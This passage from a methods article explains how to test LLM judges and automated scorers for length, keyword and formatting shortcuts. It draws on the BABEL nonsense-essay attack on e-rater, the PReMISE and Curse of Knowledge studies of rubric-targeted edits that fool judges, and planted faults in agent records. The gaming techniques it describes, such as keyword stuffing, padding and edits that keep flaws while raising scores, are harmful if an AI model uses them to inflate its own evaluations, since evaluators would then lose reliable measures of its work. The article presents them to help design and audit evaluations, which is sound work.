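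Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that beating the mismatched baseline is a low bar. It shows that a metric responds to whether an answer is about the right thing, but not that it responds to whether the answer is good. An answer that names the right medicine but gives ten times the correct dose could easily pass.

Mixing real and mismatched pairs can also make judges look more consistent than they are. The three judges agreed strongly with one another (0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but half of the pairs in that calculation were mismatched, and it is easy to agree that an answer about breakfast doesn't address a question about video games. The researchers had a fair reason to pool the pairs, because this statistic can be misleadingly low when most scores are similar, but the result is only weak evidence of agreement on real answers.

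For the medication chatbot, the mismatched answers should come from other medication questions, since an answer about car repairs would be too easy to reject. Some of these answers will deserve credit, because an answer about a different drug can still advise asking a pharmacist and will usually avoid all four faults. A correct judge might give such an answer 0.5. The tester should mark a sample by hand to find the average score they deserve. Elazar and colleagues similarly checked 50 swapped examples per dataset and found that the swap had the intended effect in 92% to 100% of them.

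If the hand-marked average is 0.5 and the judge's is 0.65, the judge is probably giving credit for things like a correct dose of the wrong drug. If the judge also gives 0.5, its scores for mismatched answers are about right on average. In that case, if the real answers average 0.75, they are 0.35 above the null floor of 0.4, but an answer to a different question would also have earned 0.1 of that.

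## Testing for length, keyword and formatting shortcuts

A large response effect doesn't show which feature of the response affects the score. To find out, the tester picks a suspect feature, such as length, and checks whether the score changes with it when answer quality stays the same. Three designs can do this.

| Design | What the tester does | What it can show | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
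| Edited pairs | Changes one feature of an answer and scores both versions | Whether that edit changes the score | Edited text may not resemble real answers |
| Matched natural pairs | Picks pairs of real answers that are equally long but differ in quality | Whether the judge can recognize quality without help from length | Equally long answers are often close in quality, so the pairs are harder |
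| Regression | Predicts the score from length and a human quality rating, over many real answers | How much the score rises with length among answers with the same rating | Errors in the rating can look like an effect of length |

Edited pairs are the easiest to interpret because the tester knows what changed. The other two designs use answers as chatbots write them, which matters because a judge might mark down obvious filler and still favor a wordy style.

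The two answers in a matched pair should be close in length. Across the pairs, neither the preferred nor the rejected answers should be systematically shorter, or brevity can become a shortcut, as it did in RewardBench. The tester also has to allow for the difficulty of the pairs. Suppose a judge agrees with a pharmacist on 84% of all pairs but on only 70% of those with equally long answers. Length may have been helping the judge, or the equal-length pairs may be harder. To check, a second pharmacist can mark the same pairs. If the two pharmacists also agree less often on the equal-length pairs, difficulty explains at least part of the drop.

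The regression has the form

score = *a* + *b* × length + *c* × quality rating

where *b* is the effect attributed to length. This estimate is only as good as the rating. Suppose a judge scores true quality perfectly, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.6. If only 70% of the variance in the pharmacist's ratings reflects true quality, the regression will still find that an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.24 standard deviations to the score. The judge ignores length completely, but the rating misses some of the quality and length fills in for it. Averaging several pharmacists' ratings helps. If 90% of the variance reflected true quality, the false effect would shrink to 0.09.

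### Longer answers usually contain more

Meeting a criterion takes words, so a judge's scores can correlate strongly with length even if the judge makes no mistakes. For example, if it takes about 20 words to state each risk, dose or warning sign, such a judge will add 0.1 to a medication answer's score for every 20 useful words.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows that a correlation between answer length and score can be misleading. Six AI judges marked answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, using the official answers and marking criteria where the examiners had published them. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But the two models that wrote the answers had nearly the same average score, even though Claude Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters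 and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230. Sonnet averaged 0.875 of full marks and Luna 0.868. Luna's average score also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort increased, although its answers stayed about the same length.

Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, not for their length. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't hold quality constant. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have brought their scores level with Luna's. No human marked the answers. Padding Luna's answers would have tested directly for a length bonus.

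On 12 of the questions, Lin also removed parts of the marking guidance. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer raised the average score by only 0.016 of full marks. Removing the official answer as well raised it by 0.074, and agreement among the judges fell from 0.89 to 0.63 (where 1 is perfect). The length comparison used the full guidance, so this inflation isn't evidence of a length bias, but Lin's reassuring result may not carry over to a judge that has no official answer.

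### Padding that adds nothing

Padding should lengthen an answer without giving the judge a good reason to raise the score. Even apparent filler, such as "Ask your pharmacist if you are unsure", arguably meets criterion 6 of the medication rubric. A safer rule is to pad only with facts already in the question or the answer, for example by restating the question or repeating a point the answer has made. Someone who hasn't seen the judge's scores should then mark the padded answers by hand and discard any that deserve a different verdict.

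It helps to pad each answer by several amounts, such as 25%, 50% and 100%. If the score rises at each step, one oddly worded sentence is unlikely to be the reason. The tester should also try more than one kind of padding, because a judge can score them differently.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found such differences in a scoring system for a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about or watch a situation, such as two friends disagreeing over how to run a group project, and answer a question about it. A language model picks out features of each answer, and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added four kinds of text to 545 answers.

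| Text added | Average length (words) | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgmental approach | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Restating the situation made answers 77% longer but did not change the average score. The confidence intervals for the first two kinds of padding rule out an average gain of more than about 0.1 points, which is good evidence that the system resists them. The result for copied answers is the opposite of an earlier finding. Walsh and Ivan cite a study of an older kind of scoring system in which the same edit raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

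Lowering a student's score for pasting an answer twice is still a failure of invariance, because the student has shown the same skill as before. A test designer may prefer this to raising the score, since it gives students no reason to pad their answers.

The stock sentence is harder to judge because, as Walsh and Ivan acknowledge, it gives some information about how the student would behave, so a small rise in score might be deserved. But the standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. Weak answers are therefore worth examining separately, especially if students can memorize the sentence beforehand. The study covers only one scoring system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

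### Keywords and headings in the medication test

A keyword test checks whether a judge gives credit for mentioning a topic without saying anything about it. Suppose a pharmacist picks out 100 medication answers that don't state the main risk, give a dose or name any warning signs. The tester scores each answer as it stands and again with each of three sentences added:

- **Filler:** "Thank you for your question, and I hope that this reply helps you."
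- **Keywords:** "Remember to consider the main risks, the correct dose and any warning signs."
- **Information:** real warning signs for the drug in question, such as "Yellow skin, dark urine and pain under the right ribs are warning signs."

All three sentences have 13 words, so length can't explain a difference between them. The table shows invented results in which the verdicts on the other seven criteria don't change.

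| Sentence added | Main risk met | Dose met | Warning signs met | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.520 |
| Filler | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.522 |
| Keywords | 31 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.607 |
| Information | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 0.614 |

A correct judge would add nothing for the keyword sentence. This judge adds 0.087 on average, nearly as much as it adds for real warning signs and almost three times the gain that would decide the release. The information sentence is a check on the test itself. If neither sentence had raised the score, the judge might have been ignoring the last sentence of every answer.

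The damage from the shortcut depends on how often the chatbots write such sentences. If version B included one in 35% of answers like these and version A in none, the judge's mistake alone would raise B's average on them by 0.03. The clinical test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a real shortcut of this kind.

A heading can contain a keyword, so a test of headings needs two versions of the answer. The tester can split the answer under "Part 1" and "Part 2" in the first version, and under "Main risks" and "Warning signs" in the second. If both versions score higher than the original, the judge is probably rewarding the use of headings. If only the second does, the judge is responding to the words in the headings, and removing the formatting before scoring wouldn't help.

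### Nonsense essays and the detector that caught them

Automated essay scoring had these shortcuts long before LLM judges existed. E-rater, a program made by the testing company ETS, estimates an essay's quality from features that are easy to measure. For example, its vocabulary score rises with the length and rarity of the words. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that takes one to three keywords and generates a nonsense essay full of rare words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) says the work took four weeks of weekly meetings. One essay that received the top score of 6 contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

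Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the scores of 38 such essays, which the team submitted to a practice site for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. All of them got a 4, 5 or 6. Of the 21 essays with at least 950 words, 14 got a 6, compared with only 2 of the 17 shorter ones. The four essays that got a 4 were the shortest. None of the essays meant anything, so the longer ones can't have scored higher for having more content. Using nonsense holds quality constant, which is very hard to do with real answers.

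ETS responded with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays and found that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 without flagging any. They then trained a classifier on e-rater's own measurements of BABEL essays and real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 new essays. Among 434,656 essays from real tests it flagged 90, and human raters had given all but one of these the lowest score or judged them unscorable. (The paper's abstract says 76, which is the count for just one of the five writing tasks.)

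Perelman replied that the detector is unnecessary because students can't run BABEL during an exam. He argued that they can still memorize rare words and write longer essays, and that e-rater would reward them for it. Cahill and colleagues' results support part of this argument. The classifier worked so well because BABEL's vocabulary is extreme. On one of e-rater's measures, its essays had no overlap with real ones. A weak essay with a few dozen impressive words added would look much more normal. A newer version of e-rater gave BABEL essays lower scores on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues say these were still much higher than the essays deserved.

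How much a student could gain this way is less clear. In an earlier ETS study that both sides cite, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Both points are fair, and repeating the test with 10%, 20% and 40% of the words replaced would have done much to settle the question. As a second safeguard, ETS has human raters review essays in its high-stakes tests if e-rater's score is far from a person's.

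A detector can stop one kind of bad response from getting a score, but it doesn't change how the metric scores other responses. After adding a detector, testers should therefore rerun the padding and keyword tests on the answers it doesn't block.

Fancy vocabulary seems to have much less effect on scores from the LLM-based system that Walsh and Ivan tested. When they had a model rewrite the answers at different reading levels, the average score rose only from 2.89 at about a third-grade level to 3.22 at a first-year college level. Even this difference may overstate the effect of vocabulary, because the simplest versions were also shorter than the originals and may have lost some content.

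### Edits that target the rubric

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested text written to meet the scoring criteria, unlike Walsh and Ivan's padding. They started with 1,056 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse one. A model given the rubric for each type of task edited the worse response to raise its score while keeping its flaws. It could add one or two true but trivial facts, hedging phrases, transition words and generic remarks about how complex the subject was.

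Six judges were then tested on whether they scored the better response higher. With the rubric in their prompts, their accuracy was 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points lower on the edited pairs than on the originals. Without a rubric, five of the six also did worse on the edited pairs, but every judge lost more accuracy with one. The rubric seems to have made the judges somewhat easier to mislead, although even a trivial true fact adds something to a response and may have deserved a little credit.

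Li and colleagues also tested formatting. They took solutions to mathematics problems that contained an error and asked a model to rewrite the steps in the style of the official solution while keeping the error. Judges that had located the error in the original failed to locate it in 27% to 55% of cases with the rewritten solutions, depending on the judge, compared with 8% to 27% with unedited ones. Some of the rise may not reflect a weakness in the judges, because a rewrite can make an error harder to see or remove it by accident. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier.

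*PReMISE* describes a more systematic search that uses three models. An attacker reads a criterion and writes responses that should score well on it while defeating its purpose. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10. A verifier, which doesn't see the scores, then labels the responses that got at least 7 as genuine or as exploiting the criterion. The verified fool rate is the share of all attacks that score at least 7 and exploit the criterion.

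With 500 attacks on each criterion, the method's own rubrics had a verified fool rate of 46.4%. After another model revised the criteria, for example by capping the score or listing things that shouldn't earn credit, the rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement among judges barely changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519.

The verifier also makes mistakes. When three people labeled responses it had flagged as exploits, the majority agreed in 72.7% of cases. If that rate held for all flagged responses, the share of attacks that succeed would be closer to 34% before the revision and 26% after it, plus any exploits the verifier missed. The revision would still be an improvement.

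A low fool rate can also be misleading, because a judge will have a low rate if it rarely gives any response a 7. So the tester should check what share of good responses reach 7 too.

These results are compatible with Walsh and Ivan's. The edits here were meant to meet the criteria, unlike Walsh and Ivan's padding, and a judge that ignores filler may still accept a sentence that sounds like the rubric. The studies also used different judges and tasks, so the kind of text may not fully explain the difference in results. A judge that passes a padding test still needs the keyword test, especially if the people or models producing the responses can see the rubric.

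### Adjusting scores for length

If a metric responds to length, the tester can try to subtract the effect. Krishnappa and colleagues did this for BERTScore precision, which measures how much of an answer has a close match in a human reply. The metric ranked their five models almost exactly from the tersest, which averaged 12 words, to the wordiest, which averaged 33, because the human replies were short and short answers matched them more easily. Before the correction, it had seemed to separate the models fairly well, with a largest gap of *d* = 0.63.

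To remove the effect, the researchers pooled all 57,640 answers and fitted a single line to predict score from word count. They then replaced each score with its distance from the line and compared the models again. The largest gap fell from 0.63 to 0.09. The same adjustment hardly affected MoverScore, another similarity metric, whose largest gap fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

This kind of adjustment can remove too much. If the tersest models gave the best answers, it would count their higher scores as an effect of brevity and erase a real difference. Nobody had ranked the five models independently, so the result shows only that length could explain almost the whole gap.

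Comparing each model's short answers with its own long ones would give a better estimate of the slope, which the tester can then use to adjust the models' averages. If a terse model's shortest answers score no higher than its longer ones, brevity probably isn't the reason it beats a wordy model.

The length-controlled win rate that Dubois and colleagues developed for AlpacaEval applies a similar idea to pairwise judges. It uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

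| Chatbot's answer | Questions | Wins | Win rate | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer than the reference's | 160 | 128 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 100 words shorter | 40 | 20 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| All questions | 200 | 148 | 74% | 2.8 to 1 |

Equal length lies halfway between the first two rows. On the log-odds scale, the midpoint between odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1 is 2 to 1, so the length-controlled win rate is 67%, seven points below the raw win rate.

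The correction assumes that the judge's preference for longer answers explains the difference between 80% and 50%. But the chatbot may write more when it has more to say, in which case its longer answers win because they are better, and the correction wrongly discounts those wins. The regression can't separate these explanations because it contains no measure of quality.

It also assumes that the log-odds change steadily with length. In this example the chatbot's answer was never as long as the reference's, so the 67% describes a situation that never occurred. Real benchmarks have a wider spread of lengths, but a model that always writes much more than the reference would raise the same problem.

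Finally, the correction adjusts only for length. If the judge also favors headings, the regression counts that preference as part of the chatbot's quality, so a chatbot that uses headings keeps its advantage. The constant response that got a high score from AlpacaEval's judge scored even higher after the correction because it was short.

Edited pairs can test the first of these assumptions. The tester adds 200 words of filler to each of the chatbot's 40 shorter answers, making them 100 words longer than the reference's, and runs the judge again. If the win rate on those questions rises from 50% to around 80%, the judge is rewarding length and the correction is justified. If it stays near 50%, the longer answers were probably winning on content, and 74% is the fairer figure.

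## Changing a response and watching the score

Padding and keyword tests check for shortcuts that the tester already suspects. A perturbation suite tests the metric more broadly. The tester edits each of a set of real responses in several ways, then checks that the score stays the same after edits that shouldn't affect it (invariance edits) and moves in the right direction after edits that should (sensitivity edits).

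The approach is older than LLM judges. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) traces the invariance test to CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language software. In 2021, Sai and colleagues deliberately damaged texts to test whether text metrics would detect the damage. Doddapaneni and colleagues tested LLM judges the same way in 2024 and, according to Dev and colleagues, found that the judges often failed to detect it.

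### Building the suite

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose original responses from across the score range.
2. Write invariance edits, such as paraphrases, layout changes and harmless misspellings.
3. Write sensitivity edits, such as wrong numbers, deleted steps and reversed conclusions, each in several strengths.
4. Have people confirm that each edit did what it was meant to do.
5. Score the originals and the edited versions blind, in separate calls and random order, with nothing to show which is which.
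6. Score the unedited originals again, and compare the effect of the edits with this noise.

The range in step 1 matters because an answer can't lose the point for the dose criterion if it already fails it, and one that meets all ten criteria can't gain from an irrelevant edit. For sensitivity edits, the tester also needs to know that the edited part was correct before the edit. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents that look up patients' data and order treatment, starting from 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's grading program and a stricter checker.

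Suppose a medication answer says "Adults can take up to eight 500 mg tablets of paracetamol in 24 hours." The table shows how some edits should affect the answer's score on the dose criterion.

| Edit | Edited text | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The adult limit for paracetamol is eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours." | Still met |
| Layout | The same sentence with a blank line before it | Still met |
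| Spelling | "tabelts" for "tablets" | Still met |
| Wrong number | "sixteen" for "eight" | Unmet |
| Deletion | No sentence about the dose | Unmet |
| Reversal | "Adults can take as much paracetamol as they like." | Unmet |

A misspelled drug name would be a poor invariance edit, since many drugs have similar names.

An edit should change only one thing, everywhere it appears. If the answer gives a limit twice and the tester alters only one mention, the judge may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the altered value. Ghafouri updated the agent's final answer whenever it mentioned an altered value. If a fault changed a request for data, Ghafouri sent the new request to a fresh server so that the record contained a real reply.

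### When the edit is at fault

Bad edits can make a perfect judge look faulty. If 20 of 100 paraphrases accidentally drop a warning, a perfect judge will lower 20 scores, and the tester will measure 80% invariance. If 30 of 100 "wrong dose" edits leave the correct dose in place, the same judge will appear to miss 30% of dose errors.

For sensitivity edits, the relationship is

measured sensitivity = *g* × *R* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

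where *g* is the share of edits that worked, *R* is the judge's sensitivity to those edits, and *f* is how often its verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose the measured sensitivity is 60%, people find that 80% of the edits worked, and *f* is 5%. Then *R* is (0.60 − 0.2 × 0.05) / 0.8, or about 74%. Removing the failed edits is better than correcting for them, but the formula shows how much they can matter.

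Automatic word-swapping is a common source of bad edits. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B mark students' short science answers. Replacing words with synonyms hurt its accuracy more than typos or simulated scanning errors did, while paraphrases and added hyphens made little difference. The researchers examined two correct answers that the model rejected after a swap, and concluded that such rejections happen when the swap alters the meaning or breaks the grammar. Some of the model's apparent weakness therefore came from the edits.

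Model-written edits have similar problems. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into translations and checked ten edits for each error type. It reports that more than 70% of the edits checked for each type matched the intended error. The best metric preferred the original translation about 70% of the time for most types, and failed edits might explain some of the cases where it did not.

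Chen and colleagues tried to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning, but their model kept adding phrases like "as is often observed", which add a claim about frequency. Annotators found that 67% of the edits in one batch of 46 had changed the claim. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't fix this. A program that rejected edits containing such phrases cut the share to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim, so the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit from their results.

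A model may also refuse to make an edit, or make a milder one than requested. Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite records of AI agents so that the agents broke a safety rule. Reviewers had to amend 14 of the 16 transcripts, mostly because of GPT-4o's safety training. When the rewriting was meant to make agents follow the rules, reviewers amended only two of 16. Without the reviewers, a judge that correctly found no violation in a softened transcript would have been marked wrong.

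Using AI models to check the edits saves work but discards many successful ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two judges on 529 edited reviews that people had already labeled. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the successful ones. This raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. That loss may be acceptable if edits are easy to produce. However, the remaining edits may be the most obvious ones, which would make the metric look more sensitive than it is.

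### Comparing the change with noise

Huang and colleagues show that a raw shift in score can be misleading. They had AI judges rate edited images from 1 to 10, then made changes that shouldn't affect the rating, such as adding a small sticker or telling the judge which model had made the image. They also included a sham change of zero strength.

| Judge | Change | Average movement in the instruction rating | Noise floor from the sham change |
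|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Model name given | 1.78 points | 1.75 points |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | Sticker added | 1.13 points | 0.24 points |

The sticker clearly affected Qwen. Gemini's rating moved further, but it moved almost as far when nothing had changed. These averages ignore the direction of each movement, so random rises and falls add up instead of canceling out, which makes a noise baseline essential. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that the same noise inflates the apparent effect of rewording a judge's prompt.

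### Reading invariance and sensitivity together

The invariance rate is the share of invariance edits that leave the verdict unchanged. The sensitivity rate is the share of sensitivity edits that change it in the right direction. Suppose a tester uses only answers that deserve a pass and sensitivity edits that should each turn the pass into a fail.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
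| Passes everything | 100% | 0% |
| Passes the originals and fails anything edited | 0% | 100% |
| Passes the originals and fails 30% of edited answers at random | 70% | 30% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% |

A useless judge can score perfectly on either rate alone. For each of the three faulty judges, the two rates add up to 100% because the judge changes its verdict equally often for relevant and irrelevant edits. Any amount above 100% is therefore how much more often a judge changes its verdict for relevant edits than for irrelevant ones. For the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested, the two rates added up to 126% on average, a difference of 26 percentage points.

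The tester should still report both rates, because judges with the same total can suit different uses. Invariance alone would also have ranked Llama 4 Scout (97.9%) above Claude Haiku 4.5 (91.7%), despite Scout's sensitivity of only 9.3%, compared with 56.1% for Haiku.

If a judge gives graded scores, its sensitivity and invariance rates both depend on how large a score difference counts as a change. Counting every small difference raises sensitivity and lowers invariance. Chen and colleagues therefore collected graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that invariance was at least 90%, which made the judges' sensitivity rates comparable.

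Some published formulas can give misleading results. *AutoMetrics* (2025) defines sensitivity as the share of damaged responses that score lower than the originals, and stability as 1 minus the average absolute change in score after a harmless edit. Suppose a metric ignores the response and always gives 0.7 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Damaged responses will score lower half the time, so its sensitivity is 50%, and its stability is about 0.99. Counting only drops larger than the usual noise would show that the metric isn't responding to the damage.

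### Finding the smallest defect the metric sees

Testing a metric with edits of only one strength can hide a large gap in its sensitivity. For example, Bagaria and colleagues' reversed HealthBench responses were about as wrong as a response can be, so scores on them don't show whether a metric detects smaller errors. A dose-response curve plots the score against increasingly severe versions of the same defect. The table shows invented results for 100 medication answers that give the correct daily limit for paracetamol.

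| Daily limit stated | Answers marked as giving a correct dose |
|---|---|
| 8 tablets (correct) | 95 of 100 |
| 8 tablets, scored again | 94 of 100 |
| 10 tablets | 90 of 100 |
| 12 tablets | 71 of 100 |
| 16 tablets | 38 of 100 |
| 80 tablets | 4 of 100 |

This judge would have passed the test plan, which included only a tenfold dose. But it accepts a limit of 16 tablets, double the correct one, in 38 answers. If the pass mark is a fall in at least 90% of answers, the smallest error the judge reliably detects is between 16 and 80 tablets, and the tester could add 24 and 40 to narrow the range. Every limit above eight is wrong, so a correct judge's count of accepted answers would drop to zero at 10 tablets. A gradual decline would be appropriate only for a score meant to reflect how serious the error is.

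Averaging over levels of damage discards information about how a metric's score changes from one level to the next. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) compares metrics for multi-agent workflows as the damage to a workflow increases. Scores from metrics based on structure or word overlap fell roughly in proportion to the damage. Scores from the LLM judge and BERTScore reacted mostly to the first damage or changed direction partway, but their average slopes concealed this.

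A rank correlation can also hide how little a score moves. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) uses the rank correlation between the score and the severity of damage to an image. This is a good test of whether the score moves steadily in one direction, but a score that only falls from 0.90 to 0.89 to 0.88 gets a perfect result. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), which tests summary metrics, counts a metric as monotonic if it moves in the expected direction at least half the time. This standard is lenient, because a metric that moved up or down at random would often pass.

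When the doses are different kinds of error, people should rank their severity, because a model may rank them differently. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored color errors about 20 points lower than age errors on a 100-point scale, while GPT-4o scored them about the same. Ghafouri used fixed rules to rank the planted faults by potential harm, but no clinician had reviewed the rankings.

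A test can also remove increasing amounts of information. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges that decide whether two database entries refer to the same thing. It removed 30% and then 50% of the evidence, and included a negative control. Removing only the identifiers showed that the judges unexpectedly depended on them in biomedical data.

### Planted faults in agents' work

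Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of the correct runs, each with a single fault such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped lab test. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately. Each judge's score, called paired discrimination, was the share of faulty copies it flagged as unsafe minus the share of matching originals it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

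The table shows the results when the judges were told to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the replies from the records system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

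Judges who saw only the final answer flagged about half of the faulty runs and about half of the correct ones, so their flags did not distinguish the two. When a fault left the answer unchanged, no judge could have done better from the answer alone, because both versions looked identical. Adding the system's replies helped most. Showing the agent's reasoning as well made judges worse at catching values that the agent had reported incorrectly, perhaps because the reasoning made those values seem more plausible.

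Programs need sensitivity tests too. The benchmark's own grading program passed all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had deleted a required lab check.

The kind of fault also matters. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested four judges by planting 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula, in correct solutions. A judge got credit only if it flagged the faulty step and did not flag the original version of that step. The judges labeled at most about a third of the conceptual errors as errors. A test that used only wrong numbers would have missed this weakness.

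### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues at the research organization RAND built the Judge Reliability Harness to automate much of this procedure. One model writes the edited responses, another checks them, and a person can accept, amend or reject each one. The harness then runs the judge and reports how often its score matches the expected one.

The four judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with Claude Opus 4.5 replacing Sonnet for the agent transcripts in AgentHarm. The judges gave yes/no safety labels for FORTRESS and HarmBench, and graded the student essays in PERSUADE from 1 to 6. The table shows averages over the four judges.

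| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct label | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes cause larger drops than paraphrases. The essay results don't support this, because the judges matched the expected grade on only 37.5% of unchanged copies, and two of the three layout changes scored higher. On HarmBench, layout changes scored 6 to 18 points below unchanged copies, which is better evidence of an effect. On FORTRESS, paraphrases scored lower than any layout change.

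These figures measure agreement with an expected label, so a judge that was wrong about the original can fail an invariance test without changing its verdict. Comparing the judge's score for each edited response with its score for the original would avoid this.

The essay results also look worse partly because there are more grades to choose from. Averaged over all tests, the judges matched 48% of essay grades, 65% of HarmBench labels and 70% of FORTRESS labels. Random guessing would get about 17% on a six-point scale and 50% on yes/no labels. Correcting for that gives 0.37 for essays, 0.30 for HarmBench and 0.41 for FORTRESS, so the essays no longer stand out. (This assumes that every grade or label is equally likely.)

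The reversed labels on FORTRESS may also include some failed edits. GPT-4o mini wrote the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, but whenever Gemini raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini did the checking instead. The same model therefore wrote and checked some of the most sensitive edits, although a person also reviewed them.

On the 16 agent transcripts edited to break a rule, three judges each scored 87.5% (14 of 16) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.75% (11 of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 89%). Even if Opus missed three transcripts that another judge caught and caught none that the other missed, McNemar's test would give *p* = 0.25. On the transcripts edited to follow the rules, Opus scored 93.75% and Gemini only 75%, so Opus may be too lenient and Gemini too strict, but the samples are too small to tell. Most of the other tests were even smaller.

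*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of newer judges. People labeled whether coding agents had met each of 843 criteria. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced accuracy, 89.4%, close to the 90.5% that human annotators achieved against the final labels. It tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. The coding agents' mistakes arose naturally, so the results don't show how small a planted fault the judges would notice.

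### Damaging good answers in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids human labels by assuming that a damaged answer is always worse than the original. A program cuts off the end, shuffles sentences, alters numbers, removes names or repeats text, at two strengths. The judge then picks the better version.

KC tested one small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten answers per language. The model preferred the original answer in 83.5% of its choices in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. KC also reports a combined reliability score that penalizes biases toward length and position. The text gives the average score as 0.614, but the four scores in the table average 0.665.

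The language comparison depends on the edits being equally damaging in each language. The program finds names partly by looking for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, and altering numbers has no effect on an answer that contains none. Shuffling may not harm an answer that is just a list of tips. KC pools the results for the two edit strengths, so they don't show how scores change as the edits get stronger. The software also offers nine edits for agents' records, such as a wrong argument or an invented tool, but the paper reports no results for them.

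### Which individual verdicts to doubt

A judge with good rates overall can still be wrong about a particular response. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate the risk that a panel of judges has reached the wrong verdict on a single item, without using correct labels. They combine three signals: how uncertain the panel is, how poorly each judge's confidence fits the pattern of the others, and how much the judges' confidence changes when the answer order is swapped and, on two benchmarks, when the rubric changes.

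Each signal becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the combined score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)]^(1/3)

where *u*, *c* and *s* are the percentiles for uncertainty, poor fit and sensitivity to conditions. In one case they were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.794. The panel had voted 60% to 40% for the wrong answer.

Across five benchmarks, majority verdicts were wrong 26.9% of the time on average. The error rate was 14.7% among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% among the half ranked least uncertain by the best simpler measure. The improvement over that measure is modest, and two of the five test sets had fewer than 100 items.

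The method is most useful when the judges agree. In one example, the whole panel chose the answer that people had rejected. Nothing in the vote suggested a problem, but the judges' confidence was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and the risk score was 0.967.

Ba and colleagues didn't edit the responses, but a tester could use verdict changes caused by invariance edits in the same way. If paraphrasing a medication answer changed its verdict, the answer would go to a pharmacist. This wouldn't catch an error that every judge makes confidently under every condition, because all three signals would be low.

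## Judges that compare two responses: identical pairs and swapped order

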